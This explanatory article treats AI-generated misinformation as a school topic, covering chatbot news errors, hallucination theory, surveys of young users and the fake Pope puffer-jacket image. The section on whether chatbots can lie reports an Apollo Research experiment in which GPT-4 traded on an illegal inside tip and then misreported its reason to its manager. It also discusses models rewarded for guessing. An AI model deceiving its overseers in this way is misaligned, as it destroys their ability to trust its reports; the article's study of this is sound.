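# AI-Generated Misinformation as an Ethical Topic in Schools

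## What AI-generated misinformation is

AI-generated misinformation is false or misleading text, imagery, audio or video produced by a generative model. A generative model is a computer system trained on a very large number of examples to produce new material that resembles them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. Image and video generators turn a written request into a picture or a clip. Generative models can produce false material because, for example, a false sentence can resemble the training text as closely as a true one.

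People spread falsehoods long before generative AI, but it has made convincing ones easier to produce and added falsehoods that no person thought up. The subject has become one for schools because teenagers and younger children use these systems and see what other people make with them.

### Misinformation and disinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. A false picture can be disinformation when one person posts it to deceive others, but only misinformation when someone who believes it shares it.

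Researchers define misinformation in different ways. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* (Altay et al., 2023) asked 150 academics who study the subject to choose a definition. The most popular choice, at 43%, was "false and misleading information", which does not mention intent. Another 30% chose the same definition with "spread unintentionally" added. Counting two narrower versions, about 40% of the experts chose a definition that required the spread to be unintentional. That share was 57% among qualitative researchers and 30% among quantitative ones.

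A second disagreement is about what someone must intend for false information to count as disinformation. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* summarises an influential framework by Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan, which defines disinformation as false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm, and misinformation as false information that someone shares without meaning harm. It also defines mal-information as true information that someone shares to do damage, such as a leaked private message. In *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence*, Kruger and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of 42 academics and professionals about slightly looser versions of the two main definitions, which mention deceiving as well as harming. Most agreed with both, and more firmly with the one for disinformation.

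A prankster who fools a million people with a sweet video intends to deceive them but not to harm them, so the video is disinformation if the definition requires only intent to deceive, but not if it requires intent to harm. Definitions based on intent are even harder to apply to chatbots, because when a chatbot invents a fact, there is no author whose motives could be examined. The broad sense of misinformation still applies, since it depends only on whether the content is false or misleading.

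The definition of misinformation also affects how common the problem looks. An article on the Pulitzer Center site cites a 2020 paper in *Science Advances*, which found that fabricated news presented as real made up 0.15% of the daily media diet of people in the United States. The figure would be larger if it included every misleading claim, but nobody can say how much larger without deciding what counts. Deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings and images that show people doing or saying things they did not) are hard to classify when they are satirical. Of the experts Altay and colleagues surveyed, 73% classed deepfakes as misinformation, but 77% said satire is not misinformation.

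### Three routes

Generators contribute to misinformation by three routes, which differ in where a person goes wrong.

AI systems sometimes make mistakes that people believe. In January 2026, Euronews (2026) described an AI-generated article on an Australian tour operator's website that recommended Weldborough Hot Springs, in Tasmania, as a "peaceful escape". Tourists went looking for the springs, but Weldborough has never had any. By the time Ralphs (2026) reported the case for CNN, the company had deleted the page. All of this could have happened without anyone lying. The error misled people because it appeared on a tour company's site, where readers assume that somebody has been to the place. A class could discuss how much checking the company owed its readers and how much the tourists should have done themselves.

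A person can also use a generator to deceive people on purpose. For example, a café owner might ask a chatbot for fifty glowing reviews, each in the voice of a different invented customer. The owner could have written them by hand, but the chatbot saves an evening's work and avoids the sameness of style that might have given the reviews away. The owner is clearly to blame, but it is harder to say whether the company that supplies the chatbot shares that blame.

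In the remaining route, a fake is harmless to its first audience but misleads a later one. For example, a pupil generates a picture of a shark crossing the flooded school car park and sends it to friends, who know it is a joke. One of them forwards the same picture to a parents' group, where nobody knows this.

In July 2025 a TikTok account posted what looked like night-time footage of rabbits bouncing on a garden trampoline. Lead Stories' *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (2025) identified the clip as AI-made because one rabbit vanishes partway through and another changes shape. The clip had 183 million views when the news site 404 Media covered it in *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis of Confidence on TikTok*. According to the article, the clip had fooled young people who thought they were immune, and some of them worried about what a scammer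 could do with the same tools.

The rabbit clip seems harmless, but from the start its caption falsely presented it as footage from the poster's own security camera. If the poster knew the caption was false, the first post was a small deceit, and the many people who shared it in good faith were spreading misinformation. The panel that Kruger and colleagues convened raised this problem with defining the terms by intent, because content can begin as disinformation and spread as misinformation, or the other way round.

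### How much young people use these systems

The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The American charity Common Sense Media (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 children aged 9 to 17 about their free time and included AI for the first time. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the results by age. Nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend. The share was 36% among 9-year-olds, 55% at 11 and 73% at 13. About a quarter of the 9- to 12-year-olds used AI at least weekly, as did 47% of the teenagers. If schools wait until pupils are 13 to teach the subject, most will already have used these tools.

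*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 57% had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork, and about one in five to get news. In all of these uses, a pupil may believe a chatbot's mistakes. About four in ten had used chatbots to make or edit images or videos, so they had already used the kind of tool that can produce fakes, whatever their purpose.

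Pew put overall chatbot use among teenagers at 64%, and the Common Sense survey a year later put it at 77%. Some of that 13-point gap is probably growth, but the surveys asked different questions, so the whole gap shouldn't be treated as a trend. Parents are a poor guide to teenagers' chatbot use, since only about half of those McClain and colleagues surveyed said that their teenager used chatbots.

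Young people outside the United States use AI in similar ways to those in it, but the amount varies by country. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. About 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Only 20% of the young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI daily, compared with almost 40% in Brazil and around 35% in Japan and Italy. American figures may therefore understate how much pupils in some other countries rely on AI.

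Children who have never used a chatbot can still see AI-generated videos while scrolling through short-form content. In the Gallup survey, 72% of respondents said they spent time online scrolling through such content, mostly on TikTok and Instagram. Common Sense Media found that more American children watched short videos on a given day than did any other activity it measured.

The teenagers Pew surveyed hold very different views of AI's effect on society. One boy who expected it to be good wrote, "Answers to the hardest questions. No need for research!" Of those who expected it to do harm, about one in ten named misinformation or the difficulty of telling what is real, while about a third named overreliance and the loss of critical thinking or creativity.

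### How schools came to the subject

Schools came to AI-generated misinformation from two directions. The older is media literacy, the ability to find, analyse, evaluate and create media. Its classroom roots go back at least to 1933, when the English critics F. R. Leavis and Denys Thompson published a textbook with exercises on advertisements and popular newspapers. They wanted to protect pupils from mass culture, while later teachers cared more about how media work and who profits from them. In 1982 a UNESCO meeting at Grünwald, in West Germany, called on governments to support media education, and in 1987 Ontario made media literacy a required part of English. After the 2016 American election, attention shifted to fabricated news, and teachers took up techniques such as lateral reading, leaving a source to see what others say about it.

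The newer approach is to teach about AI itself. In 2018, an American association of AI researchers and one of computer science teachers began drafting guidelines on what schoolchildren should know about AI, including its effects on society. The following year Blakeley Payne, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, released a free AI ethics curriculum for middle schools. In one activity, pupils write instructions for the "best" peanut butter and jelly sandwich and then argue about what "best" means. The tastiest, healthiest and quickest sandwiches need different instructions, so whoever writes an algorithm has to build in an opinion about what is best. Lessons like these began to cover misinformation once generative models became good enough to fool people.

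Each tradition covers something the other misses. The standard media literacy question, who made this and why, works well on the café owner's reviews but not on the Tasmanian hot springs, because nobody decided to invent them. To understand that case, a pupil needs to know that a language model can produce a fluent description of a place that does not exist. But knowing how the model works will not tell the pupil whether this particular spring is real, so somebody still has to look at a map or ring the local pub.

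Among measures aimed at individuals, the experts surveyed by Altay and colleagues most favoured media literacy training, which 72% expected to work if widely adopted. Inoculation, which means showing people weakened forms of manipulation techniques before they encounter the real ones, came last at 58%. But when the same experts explained why people believe misinformation, 93% pointed to partisanship, and a lack of media literacy came only eighth. A lesson in checking sources may do little for someone who wants the story to be true. In the panel run by Kruger and colleagues, 90% agreed that raising awareness in schools is an effective strategy, and the panel put research into which kinds of teaching work near the top of its priorities. These are informed expectations, but classroom trials are a better guide to what works.

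### Discernment and effect size

A trial of a lesson should measure discernment, which is pupils' ability to accept true content as well as reject false content. Counting only the fakes they catch is a poor measure, because pupils who call everything fake will catch them all.

Suppose a test has ten true headlines and ten false ones. Before a lesson, a pupil believes seven of the true headlines and four of the false. Researchers commonly score discernment as the difference between the two rates, which here is 70% minus 40%, or 30 points. After the lesson, the pupil believes five of the true headlines and two of the false. The pupil now rejects eight false headlines instead of six, but also rejects two more true ones, so the score is still 30 points. The lesson has made the pupil more suspicious of headlines in general, but no better at telling true from false. If the pupil had still believed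 seven true headlines but only two false ones, the score would have risen to 50.

General suspicion is harmful because most of what people see is not fabricated. If a lesson made a pupil reject an extra tenth of everything in a feed of 1,000 posts, 20 of them false, the pupil would avoid two false posts and lose 98 true ones. The share of false posts in a teenager's feed is unknown and has probably risen since the 2020 figure of 0.15%, but it would have to be very high before such a lesson did more good than harm.

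Effect size describes how large a gain is when different studies use different tests. It is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations (SD), where the standard deviation expresses how widely scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average of taught group − average of untaught group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose untaught pupils average 50 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60. Pupils who took the lesson average 53, so the effect size is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the lesson has moved an average pupil from the 50th percentile of the untaught group to about the 62nd.

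The psychologist Jacob Cohen, who popularised such measures, suggested calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ordinary school lessons often have effects near the bottom of that scale, so 0.3 SD from a short course would be a respectable result. But the number depends on who sat the test. In a class whose scores had a standard deviation of only 6, the same three-point gain would be 0.5 SD, although the pupils had learned no more.

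## Chatbots that answer news questions wrongly

More people now ask chatbots for the news. In the Reuters Institute's yearly survey of news audiences, 7% of respondents did so each week in 2025, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as 10%. *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026), from the British media regulator Ofcom, gives a figure of one in five for Britain. These people rely on answers that can be false even though nobody lied, as with the article about the Tasmanian hot springs.

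### The test by the EBU and the BBC

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an association of public broadcasters. Its report with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes a test by 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audiences and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Is Trump starting a trade war?" With each question, the broadcaster asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible.

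Journalists then graded 2,709 answers. They checked whether each answer was accurate, whether its cited sources supported its claims, whether it separated opinion from fact and gave enough context, and whether it attributed opinions to the broadcaster that the broadcaster had not expressed. They rated each point as having no problem, some problem or a significant problem.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. A correct answer with a link to the wrong page could count towards the 45%, so the 20% is a better guide to how many answers were false.

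| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing problems raised the overall figure considerably. Without Gemini, about 34% of answers would have had a significant problem. The four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%.

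Many of the inaccurate answers were out of date. In late May 2025 ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current Pope in answer to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer even included the date of Francis's death. Other answers contained invented quotations. When asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity gave two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and altered a third. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio show as evidence.

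The assistants did worst on fast-moving stories. Sourcing aside, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

The graders worked for organisations that want AI companies to give more attention to their journalism, and asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material probably made good sourcing harder than for an ordinary question. The assistants were also improving. Among the BBC's answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% in a smaller December 2024 test to 37%. That may understate the improvement, since the earlier test used paid versions of three of the four assistants.

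The models tested are now well over a year old, and the EBU does not seem to have repeated the test. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026, when it used a United Nations side event to call for rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news, according to Advanced Television.

### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

A language model predicts the next piece of a word by estimating how likely each possible piece is and picking one of the likely ones. It learns to make these estimates in pretraining, when its developers have it predict the next piece repeatedly across an enormous body of text and adjust it when it predicts badly. The word "Paris" is overwhelmingly likely to follow "The capital of France is" because the training text contains that fact many times. Some date is also overwhelmingly likely to follow "Adam Kalai was born on", but the model does not rate any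 particular date that highly.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Such errors are called hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements by a language model. Kalai and colleagues argue that any system that learns to produce text resembling its examples will make errors of this kind, because some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling rules from other words, but it cannot work out a birthday that appeared too rarely or never in its training data. They do not blame the errors on the model writing one word at a time, which commits it to finishing a sentence it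 has begun.

Their estimate of how often this happens uses an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist nets 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimen of their species in the net. The chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught is then about 20%, because the more species have been caught only once, the more are likely to remain uncaught. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The result comes from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later paper extends it to cover questions and to allow "I don't know" as an answer.

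The 2025 paper also proves something more general, by comparing writing with judging. Imagine a judge who sees a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods, and has to say which are which. Any language model can do this job if the judge labels a statement true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability (one divided by the number of possible falsehoods). Roughly, then:

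share of falsehoods among what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

When a birthday never appears in the training text, the judge can only guess, and is wrong half the time. Doubling that error rate gives 100%, which is about right, because a date picked at random is wrong 364 times in 365. The full formula subtracts two corrections, which are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining.

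The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains plenty, and models repeat some of them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The mathematical paper *Innovation* (2026) explains that the 2023 framework also has no notion of truth beyond the text itself. In this sense, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even a true one, and a mistake in Wikipedia counts as a fact.

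News questions are harder still, because the event may have happened after the training text was written. A model trained on thousands of pages about Pope Francis and none about Leo XIV would naturally name Francis when asked who the pope is. Chatbots get round this by searching the web. Software turns the question into a search and gives the model extracts from the pages it finds, and the model writes an answer using both the extracts and its training.

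A chatbot that searches the web may base its answer on an old page. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a working paper in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools also give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Propagandists exploit this weakness with sites written for chatbots to pick up.

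A chatbot can misreport a page even when it cites the right one. Gemini's answer to a question from the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT described American tariffs as applying to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described them as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine of the factual claims in Google's AI summaries.

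### Why chatbots guess

A model could avoid most of these errors by answering "I don't know". After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to make them more truthful, and they could reward that answer at this stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests of AI systems encourage models to guess instead, as some exams encourage pupils to.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right can expect 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 points from guessing, more than the 0 it would get for saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the same guess is worth 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6 points, so "I don't know" is the better answer.

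To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*, a test should deduct *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%, although the paper prints 2 for 75%. Kalai and colleagues want every major test to state the threshold in its instructions. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

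Chatbots have become much less likely to decline to answer. In the EBU test, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier test. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims circulating online. The chatbots it tested gave no answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and 0% a year later. Over the same period, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

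By those figures, the chatbots rejected the false claim in 51% of responses in 2024 and 65% in 2025, so they gave more good answers as well as more bad ones. Whether they improved depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a good answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses none, their average score rose from 0.51 to 0.65. With a penalty of 1, it fell slightly, from 0.33 to 0.30, and with a penalty of 3, from −0.03 to −0.40. A class could debate which penalty suits a question about a football result and which suits one about a medicine.

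Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the increase in falsehoods to the companies' decisions to let chatbots answer more questions and to connect them to the web. Both decisions made the chatbots more useful for some questions but led them to spread more falsehoods on others.

This fits the argument about guessing, but doesn't prove it. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under their proposed scoring to measure how much it would reduce hallucinations. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, and blaming tests shared by the whole field is convenient for a company that makes models. A company could penalise wrong answers in its own training, but it may fear that customers would leave a chatbot that often says it doesn't know for one that always gives an answer.

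### Error rates in 2026

In its January 2026 audit, NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims. *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (NewsGuard, 2026) reports that more than 28% of responses repeated a false claim. NewsGuard tested the same chatbots again in May, but the announcement, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (NewsGuard, 2026), gives no overall rate.

NewsGuard's percentages are much higher than the error rate a pupil would see in everyday use, because every question concerns a falsehood already in circulation. NewsGuard puts each claim to a chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from somebody who wants to spread it. Each chatbot's score is based on about 30 responses. In the August 2025 audit, The Decoder reported, Claude repeated falsehoods 10% of the time and Gemini 16.67%, the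 two best results. Gemini had done poorly on sourcing in the EBU's test, so a ranking from one test may not hold in another.

In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test six chatbots, along with search engines, on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six chatbots corrected the premise. Across all 30 questions, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time on average. The rest were a mix of muddled answers and outright failures. Meta AI, for example, credited a French magazine with a report the magazine had never published, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

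NPR also found that chatbots left a falsehood wholly unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but those of Microsoft's Bing failed on most. Google objected that such questions are rare in real use and that many of the "failed" responses still gave helpful context and links. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist at the University of Washington, Bothell, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better.

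The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) got less encouraging results in August when it asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online. More than one gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published its checks, so publishing a fact-check does not reliably correct chatbots' answers.

Neither NewsGuard's January announcement nor NPR's article gives a refusal rate for 2026. NPR's marking scheme had no category for refusals, so a chatbot that declined to answer would have counted as a complete failure, the same as one that repeated the propaganda. Kalai and colleagues criticize this kind of marking.

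### The hikers on Mount Shasta

A wrong answer can also put someone in physical danger. In September 2026, *The Sift*, a newsletter for teachers, listed a story about "hikers lost after following AI chatbot advice" (Minichiello, 2026). The original source, a statement by the sheriff's office of Siskiyou County, California, gives a slightly different account. ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026) quotes the statement at length.

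Three novices relied heavily on Gemini for information about the route up Mount Shasta and what to pack. The sheriff's office called this a "critical misstep" and said Gemini had advised them to take far too little food and water. Its statement does not say that Gemini sent them the wrong way. The three reached the summit at 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended turnaround time, and came down in the dark. They phoned the sheriff's office for directions and then strayed into a canyon, where they spent the night. One of them had an injured knee by the time climbing rangers reached them in the morning.

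Gemini's packing advice would be a hallucination if it misstated what an eight-hour climb requires, but even correct advice for an eight-hour climb would fall short on an outing that lasted days. Judging the advice's part in the accident would require the exact question and answer. Peterson (2026) reports in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* that chatbots have led to other wilderness rescues. Pupils could compare the newsletter's line with the sheriff's statement and decide how much the advice was to blame.

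### Whether a chatbot can lie

Lying usually means saying something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but it is hard to find either a belief that they were false or an intention to deceive.

In 2024 Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "bullshit" in a paper called "ChatGPT is bullshit". They took the term from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a language model is designed only to produce text that reads like human writing, so its output is bullshit even when it is correct. They dislike "hallucination"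 because it suggests a mind that normally sees the world accurately and sometimes misperceives it, whereas the model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" distinguishes two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is speech produced without concern for truth, and the paper argues that ChatGPT's output is at least that. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is trying to do. Whether ChatGPT produces hard bullshit depends on whether a program can have intentions, though the paper also suggests that the designers' aim of making ChatGPT sound like a person might be enough.

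The claim that chatbots bullshit depends on whether anything in them responds to truth. The philosopher Sarah Fisher argued that language models can bullshit, since they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true, but need not if their makers build in suitable checks. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped to predict whether its answers were correct, and they note that training after pretraining has reduced common misconceptions. Some behaviour in the NPR test also looks unlike indifference to truth. When asked how many people had signed a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT pointed out that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. The term "bullshit" fits a model that has only been pretrained better than a chatbot that checks sources.

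The guessing argument supports Hicks and his colleagues in another way, though. Kalai and colleagues compare a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs in a written exam. That student will write whatever might earn marks, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit.

Some experiments come closer to lying. In 2023 the safety organisation Apollo Research had GPT-4 act as a trader at an imaginary firm and gave it an illegal inside tip. In some runs GPT-4 traded on the tip and then told its manager that the trade relied on public information, although its private notes recorded the real reason. People who deny that this was a lie usually argue that GPT-4 has no beliefs or intentions of its own, and philosophers disagree about that. Either way, the case differs from the mistake about the Pope because the truth was available to GPT-4 and its false statement served to conceal it.

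When a chatbot gets the news wrong, nobody has lied, but that does not settle who is responsible. The broadcasters in the EBU's test complained that the assistants' confident tone and neat layout made weak answers look like finished journalism, and the AI companies chose to release products that write that way. According to BBC research cited by the EBU, audiences hold both the AI company and the news organisation responsible for errors in AI summaries, even though the news organisation may have reported the story correctly.

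### How pupils react to the errors

Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, ran workshops for 26 middle-school girls in an American city. The girls saw screenshots of ChatGPT's answers to five questions and marked each one correct, incorrect or unsure. Three of the answers were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of scientific papers, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls accepted these wrong answers 59% of the time overall, and 73% of the time for the Google Docs instructions, which some trusted because they came in numbered steps.

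The girls were most surprised by the wrong multiplication, since they expected a computer to be at least as good as a calculator. ChatGPT had shown its working, and some took that as proof. In one of the two groups, a few girls started doing the sum themselves and others copied them. Only 36% of that group accepted the answer, against 67% of the other. Solyst and colleagues print ChatGPT's answer to 32,874 × 34,918 as 1,147,010. Rounding both numbers down to 30,000 would have been a quicker way to see that this was far too small, since 30,000 × 30,000 is 900 million.

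Once the girls had seen the right answers, they became much more critical. One asked why anybody should trust ChatGPT with medical questions if it could not multiply. They were still hopeful that later systems might do things like cure cancer. Solyst and colleagues call the change disillusionment, meaning a more realistic picture of the technology. But they did not give the girls a second set of answers to judge, so it is unclear whether the girls' discernment improved or they only became more suspicious. The group was also small and had signed up for science and technology events, and the girls never used ChatGPT themselves during the workshops.

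The study is now partly out of date, because current chatbots get sums like that one right. Newer surveys cover older people than the study did. BBC research published alongside the EBU's report found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, and almost half of those under 35 do. Yet Pew Research Center found that younger adults in the United States are more likely than older ones to say they see inaccurate news from chatbots. The surveys asked different questions in different countries, but people can notice errors in some answers and still trust the next one.

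A teacher who wants to repeat the guessing game needs errors that current chatbots still make, and these are most likely to appear in answers about rare facts. Pupils could turn off web search and ask a chatbot who founded their school, what the nearest stream is called or who won last year's village show. They could then check the answers against local records or by lateral reading. They should also count the correct answers and the times the chatbot says it does not know.

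## The fake photograph of the Pope in a puffer jacket

In March 2023 millions of people saw what looked like a photograph of Pope Francis walking in a long white puffer jacket. Someone had made it with an image generator. Unlike the chatbots that got the news wrong, the generator had done what its user asked. The picture misled people only after it spread beyond the places where everyone knew it was AI-generated.

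### From an AI art group to Twitter

Pablo Xavier, a 31-year-old construction worker from the Chicago area, made the picture with the image generator Midjourney. He kept his surname private for fear of attacks. TheWrap's *Creator of Viral Pope Photo in Puffer Jacket Was Tripping on Mushrooms* draws on an interview he gave to BuzzFeed News. He had taken mushrooms and was trying to think of something funny when he thought of the Pope. His prompts, the written requests he gave Midjourney, were similar to "The Pope in Balenciaga puffy coat, Moncler, walking the streets of Rome, Paris".

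He posted the results to a Facebook group called AI Art Universe and then to a Reddit forum for Midjourney users, under the title "The Pope Drip" ("drip" is slang for stylish clothes). Neither post needed a label saying the pictures were AI-generated, because people went to both places to look at AI pictures.

On 25 March Leonardo Alpuche, a content creator in Mexico, tweeted one of the pictures as a joke, with the caption "OKAAYYY". He told the art magazine Hyperallergic, for its article *AI-Generated "Dope Francis" Fools the Internet*, that people believed it was real and that he found this hilarious. His caption made no false claim, unlike the one on the trampoline rabbits, but it didn't tell viewers that the picture was AI-generated.

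Tens of thousands of people shared the picture. Full Fact's *Viral pictures of Pope Francis wearing puffer jacket are AI-generated* found that many posts made clear it was not a real photo, but others did not. The model Chrissy Teigen wrote that she had believed it without a second thought. According to Poynter (2023), an American journalism institute, the science presenter Hank Green polled social media users, and nearly half of the 240,000 who answered said they had fallen for it. People chose whether to answer, so the poll is only a rough guide to how many viewers believed the picture.

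Fact-checkers corrected the story within days. Snopes traced the picture to the Reddit forum, where it was one of a set of four. A reverse image search by the news agency AFP found no match from a reliable source, and the Vatican's photographic service confirmed on 28 March that the picture was fake. The American television station 10TV compared it with Associated Press photographs of Francis, who was walking with a cane on 25 March but had none in the picture. Twitter later labelled Alpuche's tweet as AI-generated.

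By then some people had cited the picture as proof that the Catholic Church wastes money. Xavier, who was raised Catholic, said he felt terrible about that. A columnist in The Irish Times (2023) objected that the jacket stood for showing off, while Francis was trying to offer an antidote to consumerism. In DW's *Fact check* (2025), the Catholic journalist Felix Neumann says that people enjoy such images because of the same contrast, since a famously humble pope in a designer coat is absurd.

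Francis did not mention the picture when he spoke about AI at the Vatican that Monday. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart* (Pope Francis, 2024), he described deepfakes and added, "I too have been an object of this". He also asked how people could make clear whether an image portrays an event or simulates it.

### Why the jacket fooled people and the arrest did not

Five days before Alpuche's tweet, Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, had posted Midjourney pictures of police officers arresting Donald Trump. They also went viral, but they fooled fewer people. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ethics of Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Public Figures* quotes one explanation from Mike Caulfield, the digital literacy specialist. If police had arrested Trump in public, every newspaper would have reported it, so the lack of reports counted against the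 pictures. People don't expect newspapers to report what a pope wore on a walk, so viewers could only ask themselves whether he might wear a cool coat, and the answer was "maybe".

Poynter's writer, who was also fooled, adds that the stakes seemed too low to justify zooming in, and that no political opponents rushed to correct the picture. A reader replied that a luxury jacket, if people believed it was real, would bear directly on the politics of the papacy. The posts about Church spending support the reader's point. The Trump pictures were also less realistic, according to Hyperallergic, so their failure does not prove that Caulfield's explanation is complete.

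### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Midjourney has published little about its design, but specialists generally class it as a diffusion model. Such a model starts from random noise, like the static on an untuned television, and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Diffusion models have largely replaced an older design, the generative adversarial network (GAN). *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the method on which many later systems build.

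Training begins by spoiling real pictures. A computer stores a picture as numbers that give the brightness of each pixel from 0 to 255, and Ho and colleagues rescale these to run from −1 to 1. They then mix each number with random noise:

noisy value = √*a* × original value + √(1 − *a*) × noise

The noise is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The quantity *a* sets how much of the picture remains. It starts just below 1 and falls almost to 0 over 1,000 steps, leaving only static.

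Take a pixel with the value 0.8, which is about 230 on the original scale and so nearly white, like a patch of the jacket. Suppose *a* is 0.25. Then √*a* is 0.5 and √(1 − *a*) is about 0.866. If the random noise happens to be 1, the noisy value is:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.866 × 1 = 1.266

A neural network now receives the whole noisy picture and the step number, and has to estimate the noise in every pixel. If its estimate for this pixel is 1, which is correct, reversing the sum recovers the original:

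(1.266 − 0.866 × 1) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

If the estimate is 0.9 instead, the same sum gives about 0.97, which is too bright. The training program has the correct value because it added the noise itself. It adjusts the network to reduce the error, then repeats the process with other pictures and other amounts of noise.

The network can't work out the noise from the value 1.266 alone, because a darker pixel with more noise would give the same value. It needs the other pixels to make a good estimate. If most of the surrounding patch is nearly white, this pixel probably was too. To estimate noise well across millions of pictures, the network has to learn what jackets, faces and streets usually look like.

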